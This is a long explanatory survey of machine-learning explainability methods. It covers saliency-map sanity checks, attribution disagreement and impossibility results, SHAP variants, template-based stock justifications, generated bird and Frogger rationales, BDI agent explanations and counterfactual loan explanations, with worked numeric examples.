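*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several modifications of the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the picture, so that its scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the picture and the baseline. Guided BackProp discards negative signals as it traces the score back through the network. GradCAM takes the gradient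 at a late layer, which gives a coarser map, and Guided GradCAM combines GradCAM with Guided BackProp.

Another way to explain a prediction is to identify the training examples that led the model to make it. A direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and measure how much the prediction changes. Retraining a large model for every example would take far too long, so researchers estimate the change instead. For the wolf classifier, the most influential examples would probably be some of the photographs of wolves in snow. Knowing this could help an engineer fix the training data, whereas a heat map shows only what the finished model responds to. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a simpler approach, which is to show the person affected the training cases that the model treats as most similar to their own. Similar cases are not necessarily influential, however, since the model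 might have made the same prediction without them.

### Testing heat maps on scrambled networks

A simple edge detector outlines the animal in a photograph without using anything from the network, so a heat map that does the same may look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether heat maps depend on that learning by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output.

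The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as scrambling erased what the networks had learned. Those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM barely changed, even after every layer had been scrambled. The Integrated Gradients maps still showed a recognizable bird after several rounds of scrambling, although their pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once.

In another test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95 per cent of their training labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. For a handwritten zero, Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like. A map that looks the same whether or not the network works is of little help to an engineer looking for a fault.

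Later work found weaknesses in the scrambling test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise pass it easily, because one noisy map never resembles another. They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same after scrambling, because if a network's lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the whole network cannot respond to it, whatever happens in the layers above. Guided BackProp did better than plain gradients when they blurred parts of each picture and measured how the output changed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the two methods did equally well on modified tests with specially designed tasks.

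A method can therefore pass the scrambling test without being faithful, and a map that changes only a little may still be faithful. But the argument about lower layers doesn't cover a network in which every layer is random, and Guided BackProp's maps hardly changed in that case either. Researchers still use the test, but they are less confident that it settles whether a method is faithful. For example, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's shortcomings and treats it as a complementary diagnostic.

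### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They minded when the methods named different inputs as the most important, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One described a refused loan in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

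Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. One is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. For the refused applicant, SHAP's top input is income and the gradient's is missed payments, so with k = 1 their agreement is zero, although neither contains an error. They compared six methods on four data sets and found that the methods often disagreed, across several kinds of model. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

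*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement between explanation methods as a warning that one explanation is not enough, but notes that methods can also agree and all be wrong. For example, two methods that both replace missing image patches with grey may both make grey patches look unimportant.

The same method can also give different attributions for models that make identical predictions. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found that such models could have substantially different attributions across 24 data sets, especially when one was built from decision trees and another was linear. Each attribution may still be faithful to its model, because two models can reach the same answer by relying on different inputs. A lender's choice of software can therefore determine the reason an applicant receives, even when it does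 not affect the decision.

Retraining the same kind of model can also have this effect. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every pair). Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income carry nearly the same information. One training run may rely mostly on income and the next mostly on the ratio. A faithful ranking would then reverse their order. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings of this kind.

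Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP scores and reporting a tie when the models as a group do not rank either input higher. This cuts the rate of reversals to below 1 per cent. Their theorem concerns an input's importance across a whole model, and the average is suited to measuring that, for example when a bank wants to know which information in its records matters. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of the models made the decision and the average may not describe that model's decision.

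### Questions that attributions cannot answer

People often take an input's positive attribution score to mean that raising the input would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can fail badly. In an invented example, a credit score depends only on how many credit cards a person has, rising up to three cards and falling after that. Someone with four cards may still have an above-average credit score. Since there is only one input, SHAP must attribute the whole difference from the average to it, so the attribution is positive even though a fifth card would lower the credit score. A different model could have the same average and give this person the same credit score, but have its output rise with every card, and SHAP's attribution would be identical.

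The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also requires that the model could have been any function in a rich class, which includes those that ordinary neural networks can represent, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.

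Under these conditions, for any behaviour near a case and any attribution, some model in the class has both. Suppose a person uses the attribution to decide whether a model behaves one way or another near that case. Call the worst-case chance of detecting one behaviour the test's sensitivity, and the worst-case chance of correctly recognising the other its specificity. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

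Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

This result describes the worst case, and attributions may be much more reliable for a particular model. It does not apply to linear models such as the loan formula. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still be unreliable for questions about very small changes to an input, because their scores depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline. Plain gradients use no baseline and are reliable for such questions. The problem also occurs in models that were not contrived to produce it. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, then used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. LIME and two gradient methods could do better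 on simple tables. On images, all five methods were about as accurate as guessing, though the tasks there concerned single pixels, which seldom matter much on their own.

They advise deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether another credit card would help, one can enter five cards and look at the score. This takes many queries if the question involves many inputs, but it answers the question one wanted to ask.

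### Changing what the scores measure

Others have tried to repair SHAP itself. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. Suppose both inputs are 1, and all four combinations are equally common.

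The expected output is 0.75 when neither input is known, 1 when only the first is known, 1.25 when only the second is known, and 1 when both are known. Learning the first input raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is learned before the second and lowers it by 0.25 if it is learned after, so its SHAP score, the average of these changes, is zero. The second input scores 0.25, although the first alone guarantees the output.

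The zero is correct by SHAP's definition because it averages two opposite effects, but it does not mean that the input did not matter. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the choice of v, not to Shapley's way of dividing credit. It proposes setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, the first input then gets 1 and the second gets 0.

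Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool based on this definition, on 11 data sets. On their measure of overlap between the rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, the averages ran from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small data set about irises, so their conclusion that there was essentially no correlation is a little strong. The new scores show the applicant which facts were enough to guarantee a refusal, but not whether each fact raised or lowered the model's score, or by how much. For complicated models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so an exception outside the sample could go unnoticed.

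*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between explanations to interactions and dependence between inputs, then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. In those regions the choice of method matters less, though the explanations could still be wrong in the same way.

### Approximate models and everyday explanations

Mittelstadt and colleagues think that "explanation" is the wrong word for most of these outputs. They compare the outputs to scientific models such as Newton's physics, which fails at very high precision and on very large or very small scales. Engineers can still use it every day because they know roughly where it stops working. A person who receives three numbers about a loan doesn't know whether they would still hold if the salary were $5,000 higher, and may mistake them for a description of how the whole system works.

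Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on Miller, say that an everyday explanation answers a contrastive question, picks out the few causes that matter to the person asking, and takes place in a conversation where that person can object. A fixed list of scores does none of this by itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues still see a use for the approximations, since an expert who knows their limits can use them to answer "what if" questions. They want developers to tell people where an approximation holds and why they chose that range.

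SHAP can meet part of this objection. If the applicant asks why a colleague got the loan, the lender can use the colleague as the reference. The scores will then account for the difference between the two, and for the loan formula they will do so exactly. The lender would still have to find out what the applicant wanted to ask. It would also have to disclose the reference, one of the assumptions that Sarpong and Commey include in their framework for reporting attributions. They argue that every attribution depends on such assumptions.

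A faithful attribution gives part of an explanatory reason. The snow helps to explain why the classifier predicted "wolf", and the short time in the job helps to explain a score of 1.8, but neither attribution score counts in favour of the result. An attribution can still undermine a justification. A classifier's high test accuracy is a reason to believe its predictions, but that reason loses most of its force once people see that the classifier has been detecting snow.

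That took knowledge LIME did not provide. The students already knew that a husky in snow is still a husky. A loan officer who sees −0.4 beside three years in a job probably has no such knowledge to check the score against. The officer would need the lender's repayment records to find out whether people with three years in a job default more often than people with five.

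## Written justifications for stock predictions and for a game-playing agent

People reading a list of attribution scores must work out for themselves which scores are unusual and why the inputs matter. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) present a program that turns such scores into a short text for readers who know nothing about machine learning. They tested it on a classifier that predicted whether a company's share price would be higher ten business days later.

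They argue that most users can't judge a learned model's coefficients, even when the software displays them clearly, so their written justifications describe the evidence behind a prediction rather than the model itself.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, also found that people prefer simple reasons. In a 2000 study described by Biran and McKeown, Herlocker and colleagues measured people's satisfaction with different justifications for a film recommendation. People liked the simplest ones best, such as the ratings of viewers with similar tastes or the presence of a favourite actor. Justifications that gave the model's confidence or drew a full graph of the similar viewers did worse than no justification. Other studies found that people preferred reasons based on features of the film to reasons based on their own viewing history. But a viewer can be satisfied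 with the reason and still dislike the film, so satisfaction ratings don't show whether a justification helps people choose.

### Effect, importance and role

The stock classifier was a logistic regression, a weighted sum like the loan formula. For each input, the program calculates two numbers:

effect = θ × x

importance = θ × x̄

Here θ is the input's coefficient for the predicted class ("rise" or "fall"), x is the input's value for this stock, and x̄ is its average value among the training cases in that class. The effect is how much the input contributed to this prediction, and the importance is how much it usually contributes to predictions of that class.

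The program then labels each number high positive, low or high negative. Among inputs with positive importance, it finds the smallest group that accounts for more than 75 per cent of the total. It sets the cut-off halfway between the least important input in that group and the most important one outside it. It sets a separate cut-off for negative importance and also applies both cut-offs to the effects.

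Take an invented stock that the classifier expects to rise:

| Input | Coefficient | Average for rising stocks | Importance | This stock | Effect | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day momentum | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 | Normal evidence |
| Return on assets | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | Missing evidence |
| Dividend yield | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.9 | Exceptional evidence |
| Debt to equity | −0.5 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 2.6 | −1.3 | Normal counter-evidence |
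| Price to sales | −0.05 | 2 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.1 | Negligible |

The positive importances add up to 1.6. Momentum and return on assets account for 1.4 of that, or 88 per cent, so the cut-off is halfway between 0.6 and 0.2, at 0.4. Momentum is above the cut-off on both measures, which makes it normal evidence. Return on assets usually supports a rise but contributes almost nothing here. Dividend yield, which usually contributes little, matters a great deal in this case. The program leaves out negligible inputs such as price to sales. It also has four other roles. Missing counter-evidence is an input that usually counts against such a prediction but hardly does this time. Exceptional counter-evidence is an input that usually matters little but counts heavily against this prediction. The two "contrarian" roles are for inputs that push the opposite way from usual.

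The effects add up to 0.6, which is above zero, so the classifier predicts a rise. With an average dividend yield of 2 per cent, the total would have been −0.1, and the classifier would have predicted a fall. An investor who knows that dividend yield is the dividend divided by the share price would have good reason to doubt the prediction, because a yield of 9 per cent can mean that the price has collapsed. A bare list of effects would show 0.9 beside the dividend yield without indicating that this was unusual.

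Missing evidence is harder to interpret. Biran and McKeown, who believed they were the first to include it, point out that it may mean either that the prediction is likely to be wrong or that the remaining evidence is exceptionally sound.

The program writes the text by filling in one of the five templates for each role. One template for normal evidence gives the sentence "Five-day momentum exhibits typical evidence in support of the prediction." The program may join it to the next sentence with a phrase such as "In addition". It also adds short sentences from Wikipedia that define some of the inputs.

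The effects in the text are actual terms in the classifier's sum, so the system doesn't have to invent a justification. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define justification more loosely, as a reason to accept a decision, whether or not that reason is connected to the model's logic. Biran and McKeown's text has that connection, but it is weaker as a justification because defining momentum doesn't show that momentum predicts prices. In Toulmin's terms, the warrant has no backing. The classifier's record would be the obvious backing, but the classifier was right only 58.5 per cent of the time when tested on the day after its training period.

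The method also depends on a linear model. For a neural network, the program would need an approximation such as LIME's, and any error in the approximation would carry over into the text. Even with a linear model, the text can leave out an important factor when inputs are correlated. The stock classifier had separate inputs for momentum over 2, 5, 10 and 30 days. If it spread its weight across all four, each could look negligible and the text would omit momentum. Biran and McKeown suggest combining such inputs into groups.

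### Thirty-three people and 487 stocks

For the experiment, Biran and McKeown used the classifier's predictions for 487 large American companies on 7 July 2016. They recruited 33 people online who had no special experience of investing or machine learning, and hid the companies' names from them. For each stock, a participant saw the prediction alone, with a chart of the main effects, with the text, or with both, and then chose to buy or avoid the stock. The two who made the most virtual money won bonuses. The participants answered 1,948 questions, an average of four per stock.

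| | Prediction only | With chart | With text | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.85% | 28.67% | 29.1% | 32.17% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 85.22% | 81.93% | 83.98% | 81.31% |
| Said the information helped | 45.79% | 78.44% | 75.36% | 84.39% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

The text and the chart did about equally well on their own. Adding the text to the chart significantly improved accuracy, but adding the chart to the text did not.

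Most of the experiments with expert systems had found that explanations made people agree with the system more. Here people agreed less often and made better choices, which Biran and McKeown take as a sign that the justifications helped them see when the classifier was wrong.

The published figures suggest a less flattering reason. Suppose accuracy means the share of choices that were correct. Someone who agrees with a prediction of "rise" or "fall" is right only if the classifier is right. Without a justification, people were right 23.85 per cent of the time and disagreed with the classifier 14.78 per cent of the time. Even if every disagreement was a mistake, the classifier can have been right in at most

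23.85 + 14.78 = 38.63 per cent

of cases. It was therefore wrong about at least 61 per cent of these stocks, and a person who rejected every prediction would have beaten all four groups. The test rewarded disagreement, whether or not the person had a good reason for it.

Agreement fell by 3.91 percentage points. Each extra disagreement can correct at most one wrong choice, so disagreeing more often accounts for at most 3.91 of the 8.32 points gained. The rest must have come from people rejecting different predictions.

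They may not have needed much insight to do so. The paper also gives the share of purchased stocks that rose and the share of rising stocks that people bought. Together with the accuracy figures, these imply that about 79 per cent of the stocks rose, and that people bought about 22 per cent of the stocks when they saw only the prediction and 31 per cent when they saw both the text and the chart. Because most stocks rose, buying the extra stocks at random would have added about five points to their accuracy. A person who bought a random 31 per cent of the stocks would have been right about 39 per cent of the time, more often than any of the groups.

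All this is inferred from a published table that doesn't quite fit the rest of the paper. Biran and McKeown write that the classifier predicted slightly more rises than falls. If so, people who bought only 22 per cent of the stocks must have disagreed with it at least 28 per cent of the time, but the table shows them disagreeing about 15 per cent of the time. At least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else. The experiment also covered a single fortnight, and share prices tend to move together, so 487 stocks provide much less evidence than 487 independent predictions would.

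None of this affects the satisfaction and helpfulness ratings, which rose clearly. But if the arithmetic is right, the information was rated helpful in 84 per cent of responses when the choices were worse than chance.

### Sentences that suit the label

Biran and McKeown wrote their templates by hand and filled them with numbers from the model. Other researchers trained neural networks on sentences written by people to generate the reasons. Such a network learns what people tend to write, which may have little to do with how the program it is explaining made its decision.

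Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, worked with a classifier that identified 200 species of North American bird from photographs with 84 per cent accuracy. If it labelled a bird a western grebe, an introspective explanation would be that a certain filter in the network was highly active, while a justification would be that the bird has red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues chose to generate justifications because few people know enough about computer vision to use introspective explanations.

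The dataset had 11,788 photographs of birds, each with five descriptions written by people who were not trying to explain a classification. The network learned to predict each word of a description from the earlier words, the photograph and the name of the species. On its own, this training tends to produce sentences that fit many species, such as "This is a white bird with grey wings".

Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for sentences that pick out the species. A second program reads the sentence without seeing the photograph and estimates how likely each species is. Training minimises

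L − λ × E[p(C | w)]

L is the penalty for failing to predict the words that people wrote, and p(C | w) is the probability that the second program gives to the correct species C after reading sentence w. E is the average over the sentences the network might write, and λ sets how much this reward counts. The second program identified the species from a new sentence only 22 per cent of the time, but this weak signal still improved the output. For a bronzed cowbird, for example, the finished system mentioned the red eye, while a version trained only to describe photographs mentioned a nearly all-black bird with a short, pointed bill.

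The formula doesn't include the classifier's reasons. If the classifier recognised grebes by the water around them, as the faulty classifier in the LIME experiment recognised wolves by the snow, the sentence-writing network would still score higher by mentioning the red eye. The network receives its representation of the bird from the classifier's later layers, so the two draw on the same information, but training doesn't push them to use it in the same way. In this respect the method resembles the reconstructive explanations that Wick and Thompson proposed for expert systems, except that it lacks the clues about how the system reached its conclusion.

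Hendricks and colleagues also gave the network false labels. When it received a photograph of a cliff swallow labelled "painted bunting", it described a red belly and a blue head, which matched the label but not the picture. For a Baltimore oriole with the same false label, it mentioned red and yellow, which are close to the oriole's real colours, so the photograph has some influence too.

This matters most when the classifier is wrong. A birdwatcher then needs some sign of the mistake, but the network may instead describe features that fit the wrong label. An experienced birdwatcher could look back at the photograph and notice the missing red belly, but a beginner might take the sentence as confirmation.

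Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system by how well they explained the label for each of 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, compared with 3 for random ranking. The second best, at 2.92, was a version that was not given the photographs and produced the same sentence for every bird of a species. A good general description of the species evidently explained the label fairly well.

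The team then tried to reduce the number of invented features. In *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017) had the earlier network write 100 candidate sentences for each photograph. A second program searched the photograph for each phrase, such as "black beak", and a "phrase-critic" scored how well the whole sentence matched what the program found. They trained the critic on pairs of sentences, one of which gave a wrong colour or size, such as a "black head" for a bird whose head was red. On 100 photographs, the share of mentioned features that were actually in the photograph rose from 79 per cent, when the system chose sentences by fluency alone, to 85 per cent with the critic.

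That makes the sentences more accurate about the bird, which is useful in a justification, but it doesn't make them faithful to the classifier. A red eye can be visible in the photograph without having affected the decision.

### Giving a frog a player's reasons

In the arcade game *Frogger*, the player guides a frog across a road full of cars and then over a river on floating logs. A program can learn to play by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring and picks the move with the highest estimate. The program moves the frog right because that move has the highest estimate, but this explanation is of little use to anyone watching.

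Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed explaining such a move as though a person had made it. Like Lipton, they note that people often make up their reasons afterwards, and add that others accept these reasons as giving some insight. They treated the task as translation from the game's state into English.

Twelve people played *Frogger* while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of moves and remarks. The researchers used these to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable remark for any move. They then trained a neural network to turn a move, along with the layouts before and after it, into a sentence. On three maps, its sentences matched the correct rule of the grammar 69 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for always using the most common rule. The test checked only whether the remark suited the situation and did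 not compare it with the agent's calculation.

Next, 53 adults imagined that they were sheltering under a dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots making identical moves. One gave reasons produced by a network trained to imitate human players, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed the numerical values. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons and least satisfied with the one that showed numbers, although the numbers were closest to what the agent had computed. One participant wrote that the first robot "felt like a friend", and another that its remarks let them into its mind.

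In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues dropped the grammar and trained on explanations from real players. Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move so that they could explain the move aloud. This produced more than 2,000 examples. The researchers trained two versions of the network, one that saw only the 7 × 7 grid of squares around the frog and one that saw the whole board.

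The two versions could produce different reasons for the same move. When the frog went right, the narrow-view version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front. The whole-board version's explanation was that being nearer the centre left more time to react to a car from either side. Both reasons are sensible, but the training does not determine which of them, if either, explains the move.

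In the first study, 128 people watched five moves and rated each rationale on whether it gave them confidence in the frog, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand it. Both versions scored well above rationales picked at random from the training data and below the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the random rationales are easy to beat, because they often mention logs or cars that aren't there.

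Another 65 people compared the two versions directly. Of these, 48 had more confidence in the agent when it gave whole-board rationales, and 15 when it gave narrow-view rationales. People also preferred the whole-board version for a robot that had made a mistake, by 46 to 17. Yet Ehsan and colleagues had found that a Q-learning agent learned to play well with only the 7 × 7 view. If such an agent had made the moves, the whole-board version would have had more opportunity to give false reasons, because it could mention a log on the far side of the board that the agent had no information about.

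In fact, human players had made all five moves in the videos, so the ratings show that the text suits moves a person would make. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may make moves that no person would, and people most need explanations for those moves. The network could give a fluent human reason for such a move even though no such reason led to it.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process", and write that people who need a more accurate account should have other tools as well. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), which looks back on the project, says the first stage aimed to show that a program could generate satisfactory rationales at all. The 2017 paper proposed a useful further experiment in which researchers would add more and more errors to the rationales to see how wrong they could be before people lost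 confidence. When large language models state reasons for their own answers, those reasons may also fail to reveal how the models reached them, and the text is far more fluent.

### Agents that act on stored beliefs and goals

Some programs, called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, do choose their actions by consulting goals and beliefs, and can report the ones they used. A belief is a stored statement about the world, a desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the agent has committed to. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), such an agent typically logs its beliefs, desires, intentions and actions. When someone asks about an action, an algorithm selects the beliefs and goals to include in the answer.

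*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) sets out what the answer can contain. The agent's goals form a tree, with larger goals at the top and actions at the bottom. To explain an action X, the algorithm collects three kinds of factor:

- **Desires:** the goals above X in the tree.
- **Beliefs:** the conditions that made X possible, or that led the agent to choose it.
- **Valuings:** preferences between options, written N₁ < N₂ when the agent prefers N₂.

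The paper's example is an agent that fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. An invented answer to why it went to the kitchen could cite the desire to get coffee, the belief that it has its card, and the valuing shop < kitchen, which means it prefers the kitchen to the shop. Finding the desire works much like MYCIN's WHY command, which also moved up a tree of goals.

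If these are the entries the agent consulted, the answer is faithful even when a belief is false. Even if the card had expired, the agent's belief that it worked would still explain the trip to the kitchen. Such entries are about as close as a program comes to having motivating reasons. They don't justify the action by themselves, since an agent can report a harmful goal as accurately as a good one.

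Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues argue in *Why Bad Coffee?* that agents should be explained in these everyday terms because people see autonomous systems as working much like themselves. This is a good argument for a BDI agent, whose program contains the goals and beliefs that the explanation cites, but a poor one for the Q-learning frog, which has only a number for each move.

How much of the log to report depends partly on what people prefer. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, asked 20 trainees which of four selection methods gave the most useful explanations of virtual characters in a training exercise, and used the results to discuss which type of explanation suits which conditions. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations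 with valuings, and that explanations with a single factor were too short. Answers to contrastive questions, such as "why the kitchen rather than the shop?", can leave out whatever the two options share. According to *Ex Plan*, Winikoff found that this made explanations significantly shorter, but whether people preferred them depended on the scenario.

An explanation selected from true log entries is less likely to mislead than a reason composed afterwards, but it can still mislead if it leaves out the preference that decided the agent's choice. Not every BDI explanation comes straight from the log, either. *AgentSpeaX* points out that some systems generate explanations with separate machinery that runs alongside the agent's program, so someone would have to check that the two agree. The method also needs a programmer to write the goals and plans in a readable form beforehand, as was done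 with MYCIN's rules, and a network that learns from examples or rewards usually has no such list.

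## A refused loan: what would have changed the decision, and what the lender must say

A lender that uses a neural network has no readable list of goals or rules to show a refused applicant, but it can edit an entry in the application, run the network again and see whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people the results of such tests, called counterfactual explanations. In the paper's example, a bank tells someone who earns £30,000 that it would have offered them the loan if they had earned £45,000.

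They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They argue that people don't need to know how the model works inside to do any of these.

An explanation of what would have changed a decision can be true without giving any reason in favour of the decision. Wachter and colleagues adapt its form from philosophers' work on knowledge, where a statement such as "if q were false, this person would not believe p" describes the person's beliefs, which may have little to do with the facts. One of their examples is someone who thinks Capricorns are especially trustworthy. A lender with the same belief could truthfully tell an applicant born in June that a birthday in early January would have got them the loan.

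### Finding the nearest application that would pass

Many changes would have got the refused applicant the loan, including an income of a million dollars. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the real application, x′ is an altered one, f is the model, y′ is the output the applicant wanted, and d measures how far apart the two applications are. The invented lender approves anyone who scores 2.0 or more, so the condition becomes f(x′) ≥ 2.0. The applicant, who earns $40,000, has missed one payment and has spent three years in the job, scores 1.8. Any one of three changes would make up the missing 0.2:

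- An income of $44,000 would add 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
- A fourth year in the job would add 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
- A record with no missed payments would add 0.8, for a score of 2.6.

The last change overshoots because nobody can miss three-quarters of a payment.

With a neural network, nobody can solve the problem by hand like this. Wachter and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

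The first term grows as the output moves away from the target, and λ sets how much this term counts relative to the distance. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target. Training a network involves a similar search, but it adjusts the network's weights instead of the example. Software that can train a network can therefore usually find counterfactuals for it. The search may stop at an x′ that is better than nearby values but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

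Other researchers had already used nearly the same calculation to fool image classifiers. They looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network mislabel it. The altered photograph often looked identical to the original, so a person would learn nothing from comparing the two. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered case should be possible, which matters at least as much as being close to the original, and that the method needs more research before people can rely on it for images.

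### How the distance decides the answer

The formula for d determines which of the three changes counts as nearest. The simplest choice is to add up the changes, but the total then depends on the units. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k, the median absolute deviation of input k, is the median of each person's distance from the median value. Suppose it is $10,000 for income and four years for time in the job. For missed payments it is probably zero, because more than half of applicants are likely to have missed none. The formula would then divide by zero, so the developer has to substitute another number, here 0.5.

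| Change | Plain sum, income in units of $10,000 | Plain sum, income in units of $1,000 | Divided by the usual variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 more income | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| One more year in the job | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| No missed payments | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The nearest change is more income in the first column, a tie between time in the job and missed payments in the second, and more time in the job in the third. The lender's formula and the applicant are the same in every column.

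A counterfactual explanation can also point to a different input from the one an attribution method ranks first. SHAP ranked income first when comparing this applicant with the average one, and the gradient ranked missed payments first, but time in the job comes out ahead in the third column, despite having the smallest weight in the formula. These results don't contradict each other, because SHAP divides up the gap between two applicants' scores, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would move the applicant across the cut-off.

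Squaring the changes before adding them favours many small changes over one large one. If income is measured in units of $10,000, the nearest application would then have an income of about $41,075, sixteen more days in the job and 0.83 missed payments, which is impossible because missed payments are counted in whole numbers.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same trouble with a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search with plain squared distances returned races such as 0.3 and −1.0. They then allowed only 0 or 1. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. The three distances they tried gave this student very different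 answers:

- Plain squared distance: a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and an LSAT score of 20.6.
- Squared distance adjusted for how much each input varies: a grade average of 2.9 and an LSAT score of 34.1.
- The formula above: the same grade average and an LSAT score of 34.9.

They prefer the last formula partly because it tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes the answer easier to understand.

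The test also exposed a bias by showing that the network's predictions depended on race. For both black students in the example, the changes that would have altered the prediction were a higher LSAT score and being white. The explanations for white students never mentioned race, although they came from the same network. So if an explanation doesn't mention race, an applicant still cannot conclude that the lender ignored it.

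### Whether the applicant can use the answer

Researchers call advice on how to get a better decision next time "recourse". Any one of the three changes would have got the applicant the loan, but the applicant can't undo the missed payment. The other two changes may affect each other. Suppose the applicant finds a new job that pays $44,000. Time in the job drops to zero, and the score falls from 1.8 to 2.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 1.4. With a new job and one missed payment, the applicant would need an income of $56,000 to get the loan.

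The calculation misses this because it changes one entry and holds the rest constant. Alice Huang and Thomas Grote, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a remedy by Karimi and colleagues, who search for the easiest action a person can take to change the decision and use a causal model to work out what else that action would change. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left causes out, both because accurate causal models are hard to build and because they wanted people to use counterfactuals to find mistakes in their records. A clerk who mistypes an applicant's income doesn't change how long the applicant has been in the job, so it makes sense to vary the entries separately when looking for mistakes.

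Waiting a year is the surest of the remaining options, but the explanation describes the lender's current model. By the time the applicant returns, the lender may have retrained it or raised the cut-off.

Following the advice may get the applicant the loan without making them more likely to repay it. Suppose another employer offers the applicant a job at $43,000 a year. If they accept, they score 1.35 on their first day there. If they decline and wait a year, they score 2.0 and get the loan, but have $3,000 a year less to repay it from. Time in the job may predict repayment among past borrowers because steady people tend to keep their jobs. Those borrowers were not staying in their jobs to raise their scores, but if many applicants did so, time in the job would probably become a worse predictor.

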